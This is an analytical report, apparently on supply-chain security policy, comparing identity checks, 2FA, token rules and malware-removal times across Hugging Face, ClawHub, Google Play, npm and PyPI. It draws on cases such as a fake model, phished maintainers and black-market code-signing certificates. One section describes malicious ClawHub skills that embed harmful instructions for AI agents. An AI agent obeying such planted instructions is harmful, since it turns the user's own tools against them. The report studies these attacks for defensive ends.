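This was impersonation, using at least two publishing accounts and probably hundreds of fake accounts posing as admirers. HiddenLayer doesn't say when the attackers opened the accounts. Researchers who count only malicious model files will leave out attacks of this kind, however many people they reach. The six anthfu repositories went up during Ali and Case's main scan, but they are not among the 41 that Ali and Case list. Either the scan didn't include them or it passed over them because the harmful part was a separate script.

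### Whether a badge or a mandatory check would have helped

Hugging Face asks little of a new organisation. Its *Managing organizations*, in a December 2024 version, directs the founder to an online form and describes no identity check. The founder can enter a web domain to let people with email addresses at that domain join. Only the paid plans include the "Verified" badge, which involves a domain check.

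On Hugging Face, the pages of verified and unverified organizations differ only slightly to a visitor. The *Hewlett Packard Enterprise* page shows the word "company", the word "Verified" and the address hpe.com. The *Hugging Test Lab* page shows "company" and a web address, but no "Verified". A hurried visitor could easily take the second page for an official one too.

The badge doesn't show which publishers' models people most want to download. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had the badge but no public models. A GitHub user, myazid, asked Hugging Face to give one to Qwen, Alibaba's widely used family of models, in *Request Organization Verification for “Qwen” (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*. The request is undated and may be out of date, but it implies that Qwen had no badge at the time.

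Users can infer very little from a missing badge if many genuine publishers lack one. Suppose that 90% of genuine publishers have no badge and that no impostor has one. A missing badge then raises the odds that the publisher is an impostor by a factor of only 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). If only 10% of genuine publishers lacked a badge, the odds would rise tenfold. Somebody who already knew that OpenAI's page had a badge could draw a stronger conclusion, but would have to remember to look. People who found the fake Privacy Filter through the trending list had a different signal, its position as the most popular new item on the site.

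Requiring every organisation to prove control of a domain would have done little to stop these attackers. They were already using a domain made to look like a blockchain analytics service, and they could have registered another to match the name Open-OSS. They could not have proved control of openai.com, but they never claimed that address.

A legal identity check on publishers would have been a greater obstacle, though the attackers needed to get only two accounts through it. If a borrowed identity cost $50 (an invented price), the two publishing accounts would have cost $100. If Hugging Face had also required the check before anyone could like a repository, the 657 suspicious accounts would have added nearly $33,000. That requirement would also have inconvenienced every ordinary user who wanted to like a repository, and it would not have affected the downloads, because anyone can download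 a public model without an account.

A legal identity check would not have kept the attackers out as repeat offenders unless Hugging Face had already caught anthfu. HiddenLayer connected the two accounts only after the second attack was under way.

Hugging Face could have addressed the weak points in this case more directly. It could compare the descriptions of new repositories with those of well-known models and hold near-copies for review. It could also ignore likes from new accounts when ranking repositories, or keep new repositories off the trending list for their first few days. None of these measures requires anyone's legal name, and keeping the repository off the trending list would have denied the attackers most of their audience during the crucial 18 hours.

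### One publisher with 314 malicious skills

ClawHub, the hub for OpenClaw agents, had a much higher proportion of malicious uploads. A ClawHub skill is mostly written instructions for an agent, sometimes with code attached. The earliest malicious skills with a known date in OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* are from 27 to 29 January 2026. The attackers made little effort to hide, putting many of the harmful instructions in plain text in the first paragraph.

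By early February, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had analysed 314 skills from a single user called hightower6eu. The skills looked like legitimate tools but consistently delivered malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported 3,984 skills in the whole ClawHub registry that month, so this one account had apparently published about 8% of them. The security firm Koi counted a similar number, 335, from one campaign, and the two sets may largely overlap.

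Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a separate group of skills, published by the account krajekisbtc, that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys.

The attackers made these skills for the attack and published them from their own accounts, so an identity check would at least have applied to the attackers themselves. But hightower6eu needed to pass it only once to publish hundreds of skills. As with npm's token farmers, a cap on uploads per account would have limited the damage more reliably. Having so many skills in one account also made the clean-up easier, because once a few had proved malicious, all the others were obvious suspects. Making accounts hard to get therefore helps indirectly, because it gives attackers a reason to reuse the ones they have, and the hub can then trace more of their work from a single discovery.

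ClawHub responded mainly by inspecting the skills. It began using VirusTotal's scanner in February, and Unit 42 attributes this partnership to the early discoveries of malware. OpenClaw's *API and trust* lists the labels that users may see after a scan, such as "clean", "suspicious" and "malicious", alongside signals such as stars, comments and downloads. The fake Privacy Filter's likes and downloads show that some of those signals may be easy to manufacture.

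The rules for publishers themselves remained light. The one-week minimum age for GitHub accounts may even have been in place before the attacks, since ClawDocs' *Skill Verification*, a guide for OpenClaw users, mentions it without a date. The guide advises users to check how old an author's account is and how many skills the author has published. They can't get this from the history of ClawHub's public code repository because, as OpenSourceMalware notes, an automated ClawHub account makes every entry there.

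The security firm Bitdefender found that attackers often copied malicious skills and republished them at scale under slightly different names, according to The Hacker News. Removing a skill therefore achieved little unless ClawHub could also identify the copies or the person behind them. Scanning is the better answer to this tactic if the scanner can detect the original, because it can then catch copies from any account.

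It is hard to say how well the new measures worked. OpenClaw has released a dataset of scan results, but its labels are the hub's own automated verdicts, which people have not yet checked. The accompanying paper, *clawhub security signals*, warns against letting a single scanner decide whether to allow a skill. To show whether malicious skills became rarer, ClawHub would need a hand-checked sample from before and after February. It would also have to separate the effect of the scanning from that of any rule about who may publish.

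## Requiring a legal identity: evidence from app stores and code-signing certificates

npm, PyPI and Hugging Face let people publish without proving who they are, so the evidence on legal identity checks has to come from other markets. Google has checked the developers on its Android app store since 2023 and is now extending the rule to apps from elsewhere. On Windows, companies called certificate authorities have long checked software publishers before vouching for them, and a black market has supplied criminals with certificates that carry somebody else's name.

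### What Android developers have to prove

Android users can install apps from Google's own store, Google Play, from other companies' stores, or directly from the web (sideloading). In August 2025 Google announced that it would require every app on certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services, to come from a verified developer. These devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, by one estimate in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

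Developers first prove their identity and then register their apps, as Bayton (2025) explains. To register an app, they give Google its package name, which identifies it on every phone, and the key they use to sign it.

Google's *Required information to create an Android Developer Console account* lists a legal name, address, email address and phone number as requirements for individuals. Google confirms the email address and phone number with one-time codes. Individuals may also have to submit a government photo ID and proof of address, according to Google's *Android Developer Verification*. An organisation submits its registration documents and the photo ID of someone authorised to act for it. Most organisations also need a D-U-N-S number, the same business identifier that Unity uses. The number is free but can take 30 days to obtain.

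This process is meant to stop developers from returning with another harmful app after Google has removed the first. Google does not inspect the app as part of it. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compares the process to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a scam from Southeast Asia in which a caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and persuades them to sideload a "verification app". The app is malware that reads the victim's notifications, including login codes from the bank. Forsythe argues that without verification a scammer can replace a blocked app at once, and that requiring a real identity for each replacement makes the scam harder and more expensive to run at scale.

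### A narrower start than Google first planned

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Frey had said that the rule would cover any app installed on a certified device in those countries. By June, Google (2026) was describing a first phase limited to installs from seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

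The worldwide rollout will start with the same seven distributors in January 2027. It will then widen over several months to every source of apps, including sideloading (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). The scam that Forsythe describes depends on a sideloaded app, so the first phase will apparently do little to stop it.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on a setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). After that, they can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. The wait should disrupt scam calls, because the caller would have to keep the victim frightened for a day. Installing through adb, a developer tool used from a computer, involves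 no wait.

Students and hobbyists can avoid the identity check too. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes a free account that requires only an email address and lets its owner share apps with up to 20 devices, a limit that Google later raised to 50. Scammers might also try to use these accounts, but they would need at least 20 to reach 1,000 victims, which would give Google a chance to notice that the accounts were connected.

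### What Google's malware figures show

Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026 Google put the figure at over 90 times. It did not say in either announcement whether it was counting apps, installs or infected phones.

This gap doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because Play also differs from the open web in other ways. Google says it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Play and keeps checking apps afterwards. It says verification, pre-review checks and testing requirements have together made it harder for bad actors to get in.

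Verification might explain little of the 90-fold difference that Google reports, because Play also reviews apps. Suppose that criminals submit as much malware to Play as they spread elsewhere, and that the review stops 95% of it. The review alone would then create a 20-fold gap, leaving a factor of 4.5 for everything else. If the review stopped 99%, it would create a 100-fold gap, which is more than the whole reported difference.

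The rise from 50 to 90 is another reason for caution, because the verification rules were the same at both dates. Play had required verification since 2023, and sideloaded apps were still exempt in March 2026. Google may have counted differently, or its scanners may have improved. Google says its scanner for Android devices found more than 13 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2024 and more than 27 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of apps it scanned each day rose from 200 billion to 350 billion. Play's checks could also have driven some criminals to distribute malware elsewhere, which would explain part of the gap.

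The number of developer accounts that Google bans from Play is more informative. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives three years of figures:

| Google Play | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |
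| Apps blocked per account banned | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Bans fell by 76% in two years, while blocked apps fell by only 23%. Verification could produce this pattern by making accounts harder to get, so that offenders do more with each one, as the publisher of the 314 malicious ClawHub skills did. But many of the blocked apps probably came from developers whom Google didn't ban, so the last row doesn't show how many apps each offender submitted.

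The decline in bans also looks steeper because it is measured from 2023, an unusually high year. Google had reported 173,000 bans for 2022, before the requirement, and the 2024 figure was only slightly lower. The further fall in 2025 has several possible causes. BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025* reports that Google credits investments in AI and proactive security.

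Malware continued to get onto Google Play after 2023. SC Media's *Google aims to reduce Android malware with new developer verification* reports that the security firm Zscaler found 77 malicious apps there, with more than 19 million installs in total. They included Anatsa, which steals banking details and hides in apps such as document readers. The publishers had got past both the store's review and whatever identity check applied to their accounts.

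### Comparing the first four countries with others

Nobody appears to have published malware figures for the four countries since enforcement began. Google's November update covers adoption, reporting that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Ordinary users will therefore rarely see a warning, but the figure is almost no evidence about malware, which could all be in the remaining 1%.

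The staggered rollout does allow a better test than comparing Play with the web. Researchers could measure infections in the four countries before and after the rule and subtract the change over the same period in countries without it. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate:

**Effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without the rule)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections fall from 100 to 60 per 100,000 phones in the four countries and from 80 to 70 in the comparison countries. The estimated effect is −40 − (−10) = −30, or 30 fewer infections per 100,000 phones. Subtracting the change in the comparison countries removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as an improvement in Google's scanner.

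The comparison does not remove displacement, which makes the rule look more effective than it is. If scammers leave Thailand for Vietnam, infections fall in Thailand and rise in Vietnam, and both changes increase the estimate. In the example, if such moves had added 5 infections per 100,000 phones in the comparison countries, the correct effect within the four countries would be 25. The extra infections elsewhere would also count against the benefit.

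The choice of countries also complicates the comparison, because Google started with places where app scams were especially common, and an unusually bad period often improves by itself. Singapore had also piloted another Google measure, which automatically blocks risky sideloaded apps. Google has since extended that blocking to 185 markets, and the timing of the rollout could distort the comparison. Researchers would need several years of earlier data to check that infections in the two groups of countries had been moving in parallel.

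The main limitation of a comparison for October to December 2026 is that it would test a rule covering only seven stores, the largest of which already verified its developers. It could therefore show no effect even if verification works well against sideloaded malware. A better comparison will be possible in 2027 if Google extends the rule to sideloading in some countries before others and publishes the dates.

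Even that comparison would measure the combined effect of verification and the 24-hour wait. The wait alone could defeat a scam call, and a registry considering identity checks would want to know how much of the benefit came from the checks. If scammers began to register their apps under borrowed names, that would suggest that the wait was obstructing them and that the identity check was easier to get around.

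### The price of a false identity in 2017

The trade in code-signing certificates shows how much people pay to get around an identity check. A signed Windows program carries a certificate that names its publisher. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking the publisher's identity. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied how malware authors, who could hardly apply in their own names, obtained these certificates.

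The researchers searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading sellers of code-signing certificates. A standard certificate usually cost $350 to $500. Certificate authorities check applicants more strictly for "extended validation" certificates, which cost $1,600 to $3,000 and arrived by post on a USB stick. Two of the four sellers didn't offer these, which suggests that the stricter check made them harder to supply.

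One seller of code-signing certificates opened an online shop in August 2017. For 104 days, the researchers recorded its stock every five minutes and counted 41 sales worth $16,150. Certificates often sold within a day of coming into stock.

Buyers mainly wanted to get past SmartScreen, the part of Windows that warns users about unfamiliar programs. A new standard certificate has no reputation with SmartScreen, so its owner must first build one by distributing harmless programs. One seller did this in advance and charged $800 instead of $400. A minimum account age on a hub would probably create a similar market, in which older accounts sell for more.

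To find out where the certificates came from, Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 correctly signed malware samples, which used 1,163 certificates. For 603 of these, a trusted timestamp showed when the certificate was first used to sign malware. About 45% of those certificates had been used this way within a month of being issued. First abuse of stolen certificates should be spread fairly evenly over their life of one to three years, because thieves might steal them at any point. The researchers therefore concluded that most of the certificates had gone straight to the black market. An earlier study, of malware from 2003 to 2014, had found mostly stolen certificates.

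The researchers also linked five certificates to the online shop. The seller had said that its certificates named British companies. All five did, and each was issued on a day when the shop received new stock from the authority that issued it. The probability of five such matches occurring by chance was about 0.0005%.

All five certificates named young companies, some registered only about a month before the certificate was issued. None seemed to have software as its main business. Kozák and colleagues suggest that the seller either set up shell companies or impersonated real ones using details from the public register. In either case, the certificate authority had checked a company that existed without learning who was behind the application.

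The authorities also failed to spot repeat customers. Over a third of the publisher names on the abused certificates were variants of another name in the collection, differing only in punctuation, capital letters or an ending such as "Ltd". A legal identity check keeps a banned publisher out only if somebody compares new applicants with banned ones, and a search for exact matches would have missed these variants.

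On average, each certificate in the collection signed 12 malware samples. At $400 per certificate, that is about $33 a sample, a small expense for a criminal who hopes to empty a bank account. The same price would matter more to attackers who need many accounts. At $400 each, the 657 suspicious accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face would have cost about $263,000. But the 18 accounts behind some 80,000 token-farming packages on npm would have cost $7,200, or 9 cents a package. These comparisons are rough because a verified hub account might be easier or harder to buy than a certificate was in 2017.

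Only 7.5% of the malware that Kozák and colleagues collected had a valid signature. Windows runs unsigned programs, so most malware authors had no need to buy a certificate. If a hub made its identity check mandatory, demand for false identities would rise. This might push up prices at first, but it would also attract more sellers.

Criminals still obtain valid signatures from services that verify their customers. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used to sign fake installers for Teams, its meeting software. The group had used Microsoft's own signing service and several commercial authorities. Revoking the certificates disrupted the campaign, which is a benefit of requiring signatures, but the group had already passed the checks or found a way around them.

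### Verified badges and domain names

Browser extension stores award badges to some publishers, much as Hugging Face does. In July 2025 Koi reported on 18 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge with a total of 2.3 million users. Some had a verified badge or a featured place in the store. Several had been harmless, some for years, until an update made them malicious. A badge on one of these may have been accurate when the store awarded it, but may later have helped the malware by reassuring people who were deciding whether to install it.

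Maven Central's domain check doesn't stop look-alike domains. In December 2025 the security firm Aikido found malware there under the name org.fasterxml.jackson.core. The real Jackson library, which many Java programs use to read data, is published under com.fasterxml, so the impostor only needed a domain ending in .org instead of .com.

The check still protects com.fasterxml itself, and it forces the impostor to leave a registration record with a domain seller. Maven Central's low malware count may also be partly due to its other rules. Publishers must sign their files and provide source code and documentation with most releases, which discourages mass uploads under any name.

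Comparing publishers within Maven Central would avoid many of the differences between registries. A name based on a code-host account is much cheaper to obtain than one based on a domain. If the domain check deters attackers, malware should be rarer among new publishers with domains than among those with code-host names. However, honest organisations are more likely to own domains, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect unless it accounted for the kind of publisher.

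### The cost to anonymous developers

Some honest developers have good reasons to hide their names. EFF, an American digital rights group, gives the example of a developer whose virtual private network app helps dissidents avoid surveillance. In some countries, distributing it could lead to prosecution. Google might keep the developer's name from the public, but a government could demand it.

CommonsWare's *Uncomfortable Questions About Android Developer Verification* (2025) raises the same problem in the United States. It asks how Google would protect a developer who feared exposure for making a hypothetical Android counterpart to ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Apple later removed ICEBlock, at least partly because of government threats, according to EFF.

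EFF also mentions volunteers with little money and developers who don't use the name on their official documents. A company would hardly notice the $25 registration fee, but a volunteer giving away a free app might resent it or be unable to pay it. Such developers may stop making Android apps.

The certificate trade makes these objections stronger. A criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars can pay a few hundred for somebody else's identity, but a dissident giving away a privacy tool has no such income and may be unwilling to break the law. The check could therefore exclude a larger share of honest anonymous developers than of professional criminals. The number of honest developers affected is unknown, and Google's registration figures will not include those who give up.

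F-Droid, a non-profit store for open-source apps, says it can't make the developers of its apps register with Google. It says it can't register the apps itself either, because that would amount to seizing the exclusive right to distribute them. In September 2025, it predicted that the registration rule would end the project. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the store's users can be confident that each app was built from the published source code, whoever wrote it. This is evidence about the app itself, which Google's identity check does not provide, although published source code can also be malicious.

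In *Let's talk security*, Google responded that sideloading was "not going away" and that verified developers could distribute their apps wherever they liked. F-Droid called this assurance "clear, concise, and false" because developers would still need Google's approval (Android Authority, 2025). In November 2025, Google also promised to let experienced users bypass the verification requirement.

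That concession weakens F-Droid's prediction. The store's existing users are probably more willing than most people to change a setting and wait a day, after which they can allow unregistered apps indefinitely. But many new users will give up rather than wait. Google has also published a guide for developers who distribute through open-source stores, but it doesn't help those who refuse to register.

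The hobbyist account lets people share an app with friends and family without an official document or a fee, though they still need an account with Google. This partly addresses the complaint from Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, that such sharing will require Google's approval. The device limit makes the account useless for a privacy tool with thousands of users, so the developer in EFF's example would have to reveal a legal identity or rely on users to find the bypass.

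TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* reports that more than 40 organisations, including Proton and the Tor Project, signed an open letter against the policy. They want Google to drop mandatory registration for apps distributed outside its store, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. Critics also point out that the rule gives Google power over rival stores. *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes the developers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, who take a middle position. They say that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is also convenient for Google.

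SC Media reports that Google will not show the names of verified developers to people who sideload their apps. This protects developers from harassment by the public, but not from a government that demands their names. Users also can't check who made an app, so the benefit of verification depends on Google recognising repeat offenders and on the police pursuing them.

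## Account takeover and stronger logins

Google's developer verification establishes who registered an account, but not who is using it. Someone who steals a publisher's password or token can publish under that publisher's name, with any badge the publisher has earned.

In September 2025, attackers used a password and a 2FA code to take over the account of Josh Junon, who maintains some of the most widely used packages on npm. Eriksen (2025) writes in *We Got Lucky* that these made the attackers "essentially him" to npm. Checking Junon's passport beforehand would not have prevented the takeover, because he was a genuine publisher.

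### Three hijacked projects

Junon had received a convincing email about resetting his 2FA. According to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025), the attackers began publishing malicious versions of his packages around 13:00 UTC on 8 September. They hijacked 18 packages, including chalk, which colours terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages.

The 18 packages together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week. Eriksen cites an estimate by the security firm JFrog that people and build systems downloaded the malicious versions 2.6 million times. The packages normally get that many downloads in ten minutes, and the malicious versions were available for longer than that, so most installers probably kept downloading older versions. The damage was also limited because the malware only tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments in web browsers. npm removed the malicious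 version of debug over the course of the day, according to OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025). Junon couldn't help because the attackers locked him out for nearly 12 hours.

The attack on axios, a library for sending web requests with roughly 100 million weekly downloads, took more preparation. In *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the security researcher Solar Designer (2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account. About two weeks before the attack, the attackers contacted the maintainer, posing as the founder of a real company. They invited him to a realistic Slack workspace and then to a video meeting on Teams, where a message said that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave them remote control of the machine and access to his npm login. An identity check on npm could not have exposed the impostor, because the attackers dealt with the maintainer on Slack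 and Teams.

The first malicious version of axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another axios developer contacted npm, which removed the releases at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

The malicious LiteLLM releases came out a week earlier, on 24 March, and the attackers didn't have to trick a maintainer. The project's release pipeline ran a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. The scanner gave them access to LiteLLM's PyPI token, which the pipeline stored as a permanent secret, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Datadog Security Labs attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud. The attack counts here as an account takeover because the attackers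 published with the stolen token, even though they stole it from a pipeline.

Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM releases were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, say about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) links to an early analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it runs the registry and published them after the early analysis.

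### A North Korean group and the threat of prosecution

Amazon's security researchers have "medium confidence" that one North Korean group was behind the attacks on chalk, debug, axios and a little-used package called typo-crypto. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) bases this attribution on shared techniques, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. There were three operations, since chalk and debug were compromised in the same takeover. The case is strongest for axios, because Microsoft (2026) separately attributed that attack to the same group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet.

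If the attribution is right, the threat of prosecution would have done little to prevent these attacks. North Korea sponsors the group, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*, and is very unlikely to hand over its members for trial. Amazon also took nearly a year to publicly connect the group to the chalk and debug attack. A register of publishers' legal names would have led investigators to Junon and the axios maintainer.

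A legal identity check might not stop the group from opening its own accounts either. SC Media reports that the group has taken part in North Korea's remote IT worker schemes, in which workers typically get foreign jobs under false or borrowed identities. If the group can get past employers' checks, it could probably get past a registry's too.

Amazon says the group is motivated by money, so defences that make each hijacking harder or less profitable could deter it even if its members never stand trial.

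### Mandatory 2FA

npm introduced stronger logins in stages. From December 2021, publishers without 2FA had to enter a code sent by email, as GitHub's *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021) explains. In February 2022, npm made full 2FA compulsory for the maintainers of its top 100 packages. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022) set a date in May for the top 500, and promised to add packages with over a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents later that year. PyPI has required 2FA from everyone who publishes since the beginning of 2024.

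2FA works well against attackers who have only a password, perhaps because the publisher used the same one on a site that leaked it. The best available figures come from business accounts rather than registries. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied accounts on Microsoft's login service for organisations between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions, and the researchers scaled up the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had broken into. The estimates were 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of those with one:

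**Reduction in risk = 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 = 99.2%**

This comparison is observational, and organisations that turn on 2FA may also protect their accounts in other ways, which would make 2FA look more effective than it is. The researchers also examined 7,861 accounts with 2FA where an attacker had tried to use a leaked password, and found that 2FA stopped 98.6% of those attacks.

The figure for popular packages is probably lower, because their maintainers face more determined attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. An attack that involves staging a fake company for two weeks is a targeted attack.

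Requiring 2FA at login also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token that works without a login. PyPI had required 2FA for more than two years when attackers published the malicious LiteLLM releases.

### Phishing-resistant 2FA

Junon had 2FA, but it relied on codes. Someone who types a code into a fake website gives it to the attackers, who can enter it on the real site before it expires. A hardware key or passkey prevents this by signing a response that is valid only for the web address the browser is visiting. A response signed for a fake npm site is useless on the real one, even if the user doesn't notice that the site is fake.

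This kind of login would probably have protected Junon's account. In September 2025, two weeks after the account was attacked, GitHub announced that npm would phase out codes from authenticator apps and move users to phishing-resistant logins. PyPI reports that more than 52% of its active users had phishing-resistant 2FA by the end of 2025. It has also added an email confirmation for people who still log in with codes, so a relayed code alone is no longer enough to get in.

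The 52% figure counts every active user equally, so it doesn't show how much of PyPI's traffic is protected. The registry is much safer than the figure suggests if the maintainers of the most popular packages mostly use hardware keys, and less safe if they mostly use codes. PyPI could settle this by publishing the share of downloads that come from projects where every maintainer has phishing-resistant 2FA.

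Phishing-resistant 2FA offers less protection when attackers control the maintainer's own computer, as they did in the axios attack. They may be able to use a session that is already logged in, or wait until the maintainer next touches the security key. Attackers can also get around 2FA through account recovery, because registries need a way to readmit people who lose their keys or phones. PyPI resolved 2,221 recovery requests in 2025, and each required deciding whether the requester was the real owner. A verified identity on file could help with that decision, which is probably the most useful thing an identity check can do about account takeover. However, it might also help an impostor who has copies of the right documents.

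### Short-lived tokens

GitHub's September 2025 plan also limited npm's publishing tokens to seven days. Maintainers objected to parts of the plan, and GitHub adjusted the expiry limits and phased in the rules (Gooding, 2025, *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan*). GitHub has since abolished npm's older "classic" tokens, which could stay valid for long periods (*NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*).

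An expiry date protects against thieves who are slow. Suppose that a thief copies a seven-day token at a random point in its life and uses it *t* days later. The probability that it still works is:

**P = 1 − *t* ÷ 7**

The probability that the token still works is 57% after three days and zero after a week. But a worm that uses the token within an hour succeeds more than 99% of the time. Short-lived tokens therefore help when old credentials turn up in leaks, but do almost nothing to stop worms such as Shai-Hulud. Trusted publishing removes the stored token altogether.

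Attackers are still collecting the secrets that pipelines store. On 8 and 9 October 2026, they hijacked about 1,900 GitHub accounts and tried to extract 3,174 secrets from the pipelines of public projects, according to The Hacker News (2026). Stronger logins at npm or PyPI would not have protected those GitHub accounts. PyPI advises maintainers to use 2FA on their code-hosting and email accounts as well.

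### The 72-hour freeze

Since June 2026, npm has frozen the accounts behind its most widely used packages for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a 2FA recovery code, according to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts*. During the freeze, nobody can use the account to publish, manage tokens or change who belongs to an organisation. npm also sends an alert to the previous email address.

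The axios attackers changed the account's email address to one of their own, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* (2026). The freeze would have stopped them from publishing that night if it had existed. The freeze might not have applied in Junon's case. The attackers reset his 2FA, but he told Eriksen he thought his email address had stayed the same.

Attackers can adapt by not changing the account's email address. Changing it locks out the owner and gives the attackers more time, but they can publish without doing so. The axios attackers did change the address, and their releases were still detected and removed within three hours. An attacker who skips the change might lose access sooner but could still reach many users first.

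The freeze also depends on the owner noticing the takeover. In all three cases, outsiders raised the alarm because they saw a malicious release. During a freeze there is no release to see, so the alert to the old address may be the only warning. The owner might miss it while on holiday, or the attackers might control that mailbox too. After 72 hours, the account returns to normal without anyone having to confirm the change.

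The freeze also delays honest maintainers. One who changes an email address on Monday can't publish an urgent security fix until Thursday, unless npm's support staff intervene. Restricting the freeze to high-impact accounts delays fewer maintainers, but it leaves out the many small packages that a worm can use to spread.

### Staged publishing

In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends that the pipeline upload the release and that a person then approve it from a trusted device. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) explains that the pipeline can still use any type of token to queue a release, because the 2FA check happens at approval.

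npm's queue is the most direct defense against an attack like the one on LiteLLM. A thief with a pipeline's token could upload a malicious release, but it would wait there until a maintainer approved it. A maintainer who hadn't started a release would have good reason to be suspicious. LiteLLM is on PyPI, so npm's queue could not have protected it, but PyPI recommends a similar setup that requires someone to approve the pipeline's release on GitHub.

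Approval is less useful when the malicious code is inside a release that the maintainer was expecting. If attackers have altered the pipeline, the release appears in the queue with the right version number at the right time, and a busy maintainer may approve it without examining the files. The 2FA prompt shows only that the maintainer was present. The risk of careless approval grows with the number of releases, and some developers who publish many packages together have asked npm to let them approve the whole batch at once.

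Staged publishing would not have stopped Junon's attackers either. They had reset his 2FA, so they could have approved their own releases. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would be a greater obstacle, but many packages have only one active maintainer.

For now, coverage is limited because projects have to opt in. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that many of GitHub's other changes in 2026 altered default settings instead. GitHub says that around January 2027, tokens that bypass 2FA will be able to send new releases only to the queue, which should increase coverage.

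### How quickly PyPI removes malware

Malware that gets past these defences does harm until the registry removes it. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days.

A day is a good response time for a little-known new package, but a long one for a popular package that has been hijacked. The malicious LiteLLM releases averaged about 780 downloads a minute, which would have added up to about 190,000 in four hours and 1.1 million in a day. Response time also excludes the period before anyone reports the package, and nobody reported the LiteLLM releases for the first 79 minutes.

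PyPI can now quarantine a project automatically when trusted researchers report it, without waiting for an administrator. It did this three days after the LiteLLM attack, when TeamPCP hijacked telnyx, a package for telephone services. The quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, longer than for LiteLLM, so automation doesn't help much until enough people have noticed the problem.

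### Did stronger controls reduce malware on PyPI and NuGet?

ReversingLabs (2026) reports that detected malware fell in 2025 by 43% on PyPI and by 60% on NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET software. It says the declines "coincided with" investment in controls such as mandatory 2FA and trusted publishing, and that these controls are driving attackers to less protected platforms. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* (2026) describes the link for PyPI as direct.

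The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The PyPI counts below are from Security Boulevard, the npm count is from ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026), and the dates for trusted publishing are from GitHub's September 2025 plan.

| Registry | Malware detected by ReversingLabs | Trusted publishing available since |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 1,575 in 2024, 891 in 2025 (down 43%) | April 2023 |
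| NuGet | Down 60% in 2025 | September 2025 |
| npm | More than doubled, to 10,819 in 2025 | July 2025 |

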